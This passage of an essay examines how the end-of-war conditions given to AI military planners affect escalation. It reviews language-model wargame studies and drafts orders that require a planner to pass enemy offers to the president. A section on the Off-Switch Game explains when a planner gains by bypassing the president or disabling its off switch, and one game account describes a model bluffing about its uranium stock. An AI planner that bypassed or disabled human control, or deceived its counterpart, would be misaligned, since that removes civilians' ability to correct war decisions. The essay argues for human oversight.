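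Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how knowing the deadline affects whether models go to war. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Every game could last at most ten rounds, but the players knew this in only some versions. He ran 20 games with each of four models in each version. War broke out in 65 percent of games when the players did not know the limit and in all games when they did. When players who did not know the limit could send each other public messages, the figure fell to 42.5 percent.

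This is better evidence that a known end date makes models more aggressive, though it concerns how wars start. It is also the textbook result, because with payoffs like these, attacking is the best move in the last round, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument often appeared in the models' private reasoning, and it may have been repeated from their training data. Still, the two studies together suggest that ordering a planner to obtain surrender by a fixed date could be riskier than giving it the same order without a date.

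### Half a point for giving in

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) built a board game in which surrender earns something, and fifteen models played 54 matches of it. Each player tries to destroy the enemy's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Players build mines, tanks and a missile silo, and see only the ground near their own pieces. The bomb normally takes 25 units of uranium, and each side's stock is secret. A win is worth three points, a draw one and a defeat nothing. Players can also exchange messages and make three kinds of binding offer.

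| Offer | Made | Accepted | Effect if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 14 | 1 | The match ends as a draw, one point each |
| Ceasefire | 46 | 3 | No attacks for three turns, but either side may still launch the bomb |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 | The side that made it gets three points, the side that gives in gets half a point |

Gemini Flash 3.5 won two matches by ultimatum and DeepSeek V4 Pro won one. Ricci does not name the models that gave in, but the half points in his league table show that they were Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi 2.6, all of which finished in the bottom six. Forty-six of the other matches ended with a nuclear strike and four with a tank attack.

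The only peace came on turn 16, when DeepSeek told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo, and that GLM could accept a draw or face defeat. DeepSeek actually had 24 units, and GLM had 11. GLM treated the threat as real and accepted the draw, which was probably the right decision because DeepSeek was only one unit short.

The scoring explains most of the other refusals of peace. A win is worth three times as much as a draw, so a model should accept peace only if it thinks its chance of winning is below one in three. Unless mutual destruction is likely, at least one of the two sides has a better chance than that and should refuse, so two well-informed players would almost never agree to peace.

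Unlike most real wars, the game has no bargaining range (settlements that both sides prefer to fighting on), because the players' combined score is three points after a victory and only two after a peace. Mutual destruction, which leaves both players with nothing, could have created such a range, but it never happened in the 54 matches.

By the same arithmetic, a model should accept an ultimatum if its chance of winning is below one in six. Many losing models probably did not know how badly they were doing, because they could not see the enemy's uranium. The messages didn't help them much, because losers and winners made threats or boasts at nearly the same rate. By a keyword count, these appeared in 28 percent of the losers' messages in the last four turns and 27 percent of the winners'. Ceasefires also created a commitment problem, since a player who agreed to one gave the enemy three safe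 turns to finish its bomb.

The instructions set destroying the enemy base as the war aim, but also told the models that giving up a hopeless position would earn more than fighting on. Three models gave up, which is some evidence against the idea that training has made language models incapable of surrender. The comparison with the nuclear crisis game is rough, though, because the three models in that game were different.

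### Chance, wording and missing people

A model may give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models five times each, shuffling the answer options every time. On the prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Those prompts offered "no escalation" as an option but not settlement or surrender, so the benchmark is more useful here as a measure of consistency than of willingness to settle.

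That inconsistency is a problem for Payne, who had six games for each pair of rivals and spread them over different scenarios. A rerun might well have changed who won, and GPT-5.2's reversal is based on twelve games. The lack of concessions is better supported because it holds for all three models. But even if one game in ten normally produced a concession, there would be about an 11 percent chance of seeing none in 21 games.

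Details that should not matter can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of escalation between two invented countries and asked for one last decision, varying only the language. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game without retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Among their own eight models, three chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when they were given extra sentences stating that the state's survival was in danger and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response.

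Neither Payne nor Ricci had people play the same game as the models. Real governments usually settle for less than total victory, but officers who played the nuclear crisis game under the same rules, with the same warnings about weakness, might not have conceded anything either. The 2024 comparison with experts is no substitute, because it used older models and a different crisis.

The newer results are also becoming dated. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, while the cheating tests described in the previous section used Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ricci tested more recent models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark from Jensen and colleagues came out two months later but included some older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any of these findings may no longer hold for current models.

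### An experiment on the war aim

None of these studies varied the termination condition. Chupilkin changed the number of players, what they knew about the length of the game and whether they could talk, but not the rules for ending it. The nuclear crisis game and the board game each used one set of victory conditions for both sides. These studies therefore can't show whether telling a model to accept only unconditional surrender makes it fight longer.

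A researcher could test this with a single decision after a fixed history, as in the Japanese-language study. The model would advise a government that is winning a long war against an enemy that has offered to disarm and accept occupation if it can keep its monarch. Fighting on would kill a million people and have a stated chance of bringing full surrender. If the campaign failed, the same offer would still be open. The researcher would vary the aim and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

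| Version | Aim given to the model |
|---|---|
| Open | End the war on the best terms available |
| Bare demand | Accept only unconditional surrender |
| Defined demand | Accept only unconditional surrender, meaning that the enemy government accepts without any reservation |
| Priced demand | The defined demand, but stopping short of it counts as a loss of 20 million lives |

The researcher would run each version with the chance of full surrender set at 50, 10, 2 and 0.01 percent. Running each of the 16 combinations 100 times would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points and require 1,600 answers from each model. Jensen and colleagues collected nearly 48,000 from each of theirs, so cost is not much of an obstacle. The researcher should also word the prompts several ways and use invented countries, because every model has been trained on text about how the war with Japan ended.

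The open version would show how much weight each model's recommendations give to full surrender when nobody has demanded it. If a model's answers to the bare demand are much the same as its answers to the open version, it is treating the phrase as a strong preference, as people usually do. If it still recommends fighting when the chance of full surrender is 0.01 percent, it is treating the condition as absolute. The version that assigns full surrender a value in lives has correct answers to check against. When that value is 20 million lives, the model should recommend fighting on if the chance is 10 percent or more and settling if it is 2 percent or less.

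Before choosing, the model should write its own list of the government's options, to show whether it mentions the enemy's offer. Military officers should get the same prompts, to show whether refusing to settle is specific to models.

A second stage could test whether the absolute aim works as a threat. Two models would play full games in which fighting harms both and they can agree to stop. One model would have the absolute aim, and in half the games the other would know this. If the other model gave in earlier when it knew, that would support the best argument for an absolute condition, at least among models.

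## How could the condition be written so that people can still revise it?

The simplest way to keep the condition revisable is to give the planner the reasons for the demand along with the demand, and to require it to pass serious enemy offers to the people who can change the order. American war planning already reserves that power for civilians. The main drawback is that an enemy who knows the demand can change may hold out longer. Experiments on automated threats suggest that this effect is real but probably not large.

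### Who sets the end state now

American military planners call termination conditions "termination criteria". The December 2020 edition of *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0), the US military's main planning manual, defines these as the standards an operation must meet before it can end. The president or the secretary of defense approves them. The manual also defines a military end state as the conditions under which all military objectives have been achieved. After that point, the president normally no longer needs armed force as the main way to achieve any remaining national aims.

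Commanders and their staffs propose the criteria early, because the rest of the plan depends on them. They keep assessing the campaign once it begins, and a commander who thinks the aims no longer fit can recommend new ones. The manual leaves the timing of any review to judgement, and it sets no date or number of deaths at which the president must look at the criteria again. Officers may also depart from the manual. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, doctrine is official advice and "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". A planning program can depart from its instructions in this way only if somebody writes it to allow that.

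Headquarters have begun to use such programs. By March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had given Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a planning system for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". The first planned uses include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and strategic assessment (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Pacific command planned to use the work in Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The Army is experimenting with a program called COA-GPT, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

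In the second of the Air Force's DASH experiments, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people, according to Air University. Some AI-written plans were unworkable, and an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to check them and decide "for the foreseeable future". Checking 6,000 plans at one minute each would take one person 100 hours.

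The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable. The programs took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable. These figures compare the best program with typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training does not usually cover the scenario.

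None of these accounts describes a tool with authority over war aims. In the third DASH experiment, the plans had to fit the commander's intent, which a person had set, and people made the final decisions. Thunderforge's strategic assessments could still influence war aims, because a president relies partly on reports of how the campaign is going when deciding whether to change those aims.

### Five changes to the order

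Iran's decision to fight on in June 1982 is a convenient example because Iraq had just offered a ceasefire. The table shows how an order to an AI planner might have read.

| Change | Example clause |
|---|---|
| State the purpose | "The aim is that Iraq does not invade again." |
| Separate essential conditions from labels | "Iraqi troops must be behind the 1975 border, with observers on it. Iraq need not call itself the aggressor." |
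| Put a finite price on falling short | "Stopping without these conditions counts as a loss of 200,000 lives." |
| Require renewed approval | "Khomeini must renew this order by 1 January 1983, or after 30,000 more Iranian deaths if that comes first." |
| Report near-matches | "Send Khomeini any offer that meets an essential condition, with a list of what it lacks." |

A stated purpose helps with cases the drafters did not foresee, but it can also widen a war. Iranian commanders could have argued that Iraq would invade again unless they overthrew Saddam Hussein. The order should therefore let the planner use the purpose to question a condition, but never to add one.

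To tell an essential condition from a label, officials can ask what the enemy could still do to them if it met every other condition but refused this one. If Iraq had withdrawn behind a border monitored by observers but denied starting the war, it could have done Iran little military harm. The answer is less clear when a label affects money. Blame for the war did, because Iran wanted reparations.

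The penalty for stopping before the condition is met has to be low enough for real losses to exceed it. Otherwise the condition is absolute in practice, as the earlier calculation showed.

A renewal clause would have helped Iran most. In July 1988 Khomeini got a full estimate of what victory would take, and this clause would have obliged someone to give him one by January 1983. The United States already has such a rule. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration stayed in the Libyan campaign past the sixtieth day by arguing that its part did not amount to "hostilities". Officials can evade a renewal clause in the same way if its trigger is open to interpretation, so a count of deaths or a calendar date is a better trigger than a term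 such as "hostilities".

The renewal date must not become a deadline for winning, given how some models behaved in simulated wars with a known end. If the date passes without a decision, the fighting should continue under existing orders, and the planner should add the best available settlement to every list of options.

### A clause for Japan

An order for the summer of 1945 could combine all five changes:

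> The purpose is to leave Japan unable to attack its neighbours again. Three conditions are essential. Every Japanese commander must have orders to lay down his arms from an authority he obeys, the Supreme Commander must be able to overrule the emperor and the government, and Allied troops must be free to occupy any place in Japan that the Allies choose. The words "unconditional surrender", the emperor's title and the future of the monarchy are not essential. The planner counts ending the war without any one of the essential conditions as equal to losing 500,000 lives. It may not reject any offer from the Japanese government, and must send each one to the president in full within an hour. With each offer, it lists the conditions that the offer meets, fails or leaves unclear, and adds a question that would settle each doubt. The president must renew this order by 1 November 1945, or after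 20,000 more American deaths if that comes first. If he does not, existing orders stand, and the planner includes a settlement in every list of options.

Japan's offer of 10 August accepted the Potsdam Declaration but reserved the emperor's prerogatives.

| Essential condition | Offer of 10 August |
|---|---|
| Orders to lay down arms | Unclear: Potsdam requires them, but the emperor would keep supreme command |
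| Supreme Commander can overrule the emperor | Fails |
| Occupation | Meets it, since Potsdam lets the Allies choose the places |

The planner would not have stopped. It would have reported to Truman that the offer failed one condition, and suggested asking whether Japan accepted that the Supreme Commander could overrule the emperor. Byrnes made almost exactly that point in his reply the next day. A planner that required the words "unconditional surrender" would have rejected the offer. If any acceptance of the Potsdam Declaration had been enough, the planner might have stopped at once and left Hirohito in command of the army.

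This test is easy to pass because the clause was drafted with knowledge of how the war ended. Officials in July 1945 might have listed the end of the monarchy as essential, since some of them distrusted the institution. The planner would then have reported two failures instead of one, but Truman would still have seen the offer within an hour. So the duty to report protects against a badly drafted list, which makes it the most valuable of the five changes.

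The clause also does not specify whether bombing continues while the president considers an offer, a question Stimson raised on 10 August. A president could reasonably decide either way, and the order should record the choice.

### Why a planner might defer

An order to report offers works only if the planner follows it even when it calculates that fighting on is better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine has an incentive to let people stop it.

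"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that is considering an action but does not know for certain how valuable it would be to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person.

Suppose an AI planner is considering a new offensive. It calculates a 60 percent chance that the president would want the offensive on reflection, in which case it is worth 40, and a 40 percent chance that it is a mistake, worth −30. Acting at once is worth 12 on average (24 minus 12). Waiting for the president to decide is worth 24 if he always judges correctly, since he would stop the offensive whenever it is a mistake. Waiting is worth more because the planner learns from his decision whether the offensive is right.

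The table shows how often the president can judge wrongly before the planner does better by bypassing him.

| Chance the offensive is right | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 12 | 24 | 33 percent of the time |
| 80 percent | 26 | 32 | 16 percent |
| 95 percent | 36.5 | 38 | 4 percent |
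| 100 percent | 40 | 40 | Never better |

A planner with an absolute termination condition is in the bottom row of the table, because its order leaves it with no doubt about what people want. It gains nothing by waiting for the president to decide, even if the president never makes mistakes, and it does worse by waiting if the president sometimes does. If people include the purpose in the order, and add that the listed conditions may serve that purpose badly, the planner has some doubt about what they want and moves up the table.

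The table assumes that the president is equally likely to err whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when the stakes are low, and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both of those assumptions as usually unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and error. The thresholds therefore depend on what the robot believes and how people err in each case.

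The errors that matter here are about what the president wants. A president can be bad at routing bombers and still be the best judge of whether letting Japan keep its emperor is acceptable. A planner that learned from the DASH results that people's tactical plans fail half the time might wrongly conclude that it should ignore people's judgment about everything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two other ways in which the result can fail. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about its objective from that source and then decide for itself. A planner could do this by reading the president's speeches and concluding that it already knew what he wanted. Uncertainty about its objective also makes a machine less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions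 it can choose from, which is large for a planner comparing thousands of courses of action.

The person in the game also knows what the action is worth. But a president deciding whether to launch an offensive relies on forecasts, some of which may come from the planner, so he needs to see the enemy's full offer and a second estimate from his own staff.

A language model does not normally do this calculation before it answers, so the game is better evidence for how to write the order than for how any current system would treat it.

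### The case for a demand nobody can revise

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the main argument against keeping the condition revisable. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, an enemy might give in sooner to a demand that nobody can soften.

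Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes a threat more credible. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In a second version, Putin threatened to retaliate with at least one nuclear weapon. Some respondents read that he had ordered his forces to carry out the threat, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

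The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read about automation put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, than those who read about a human decision. Twenty percent of the automation group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

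The second study, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

In the third study, 117 members of Parliament read both explicit threats. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1 percent after the automated one. Automation therefore added almost nothing to the threat's credibility, but the MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

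These results give Schelling's argument some support, more from the public than from the politicians. They also suggest that a government can gain much of the credibility by stating its essential conditions plainly, while still letting a president revise them.

However, the experiments tested something very different from a demand for surrender. Putin's threat was meant to deter NATO from acting, and it is harder to make an enemy give up a war it is already fighting. The respondents were also assured that the launch system was on. An enemy would have to believe for months on end that a government could not edit its own planner's instructions, and no government could easily prove that. Even the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Dead Hand system left the launch to an officer in a bunker.

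Rigidity would matter most against men like Anami and Umezu, who planned to outlast the American demand. But they wanted Japan to avoid occupation and to disarm its own forces, and the clause for Japan allows neither.

### Enemies, allies and leaders

An enemy who learned of the clause could still exploit it. A threshold of 20,000 American deaths would have given Anami a target for the battle on Kyushu. The government can publish only the essential conditions and keep secret the thresholds and how much it will sacrifice, but secrets leak, as the Morgenthau plan did. A safer approach is to make reaching the threshold of little use to the enemy. Under the clause, reaching it obliges the president to renew the order but does not stop the war. That might still encourage a general who thinks one more bloody month would change the president's mind, though Anami thought so without any such clause.

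Allies may see a revisable demand as the first step towards a separate peace. But even a fixed demand did not stop Stalin from suspecting one in 1945, after the western Allies kept his officers out of the talks in Switzerland. Showing allies every offer when the president sees it would address this suspicion better than a rigid formula. Consultation can also be quick, as in August 1945, when Washington got replies from London and Moscow within about a day. The threshold for revising the demand is harder to share, because an ally with enemy troops on its soil will usually want a higher one. A government that sets the number alone will probably face a quarrel if it becomes known.

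Leaders can also use flexibility to claim a success they have not had, as Trump did over Iran in June 2026. The order can make this harder by separating the decision to stop from the record of what the enemy has conceded. The president may end the war at any time, even if no condition has been met, but military staff then report in writing which conditions the enemy has met. Any change to the list should be dated, signed and sent to the legislature, so that nobody can fail to destroy the enemy's missiles and then quietly drop that aim. A president with a loyal staff and a compliant legislature could get around this too, but the record would still help the officials who have to deal with the unmet conditions. In Iran's case, they would have known in June that nobody had settled who controlled the Strait of Hormuz.
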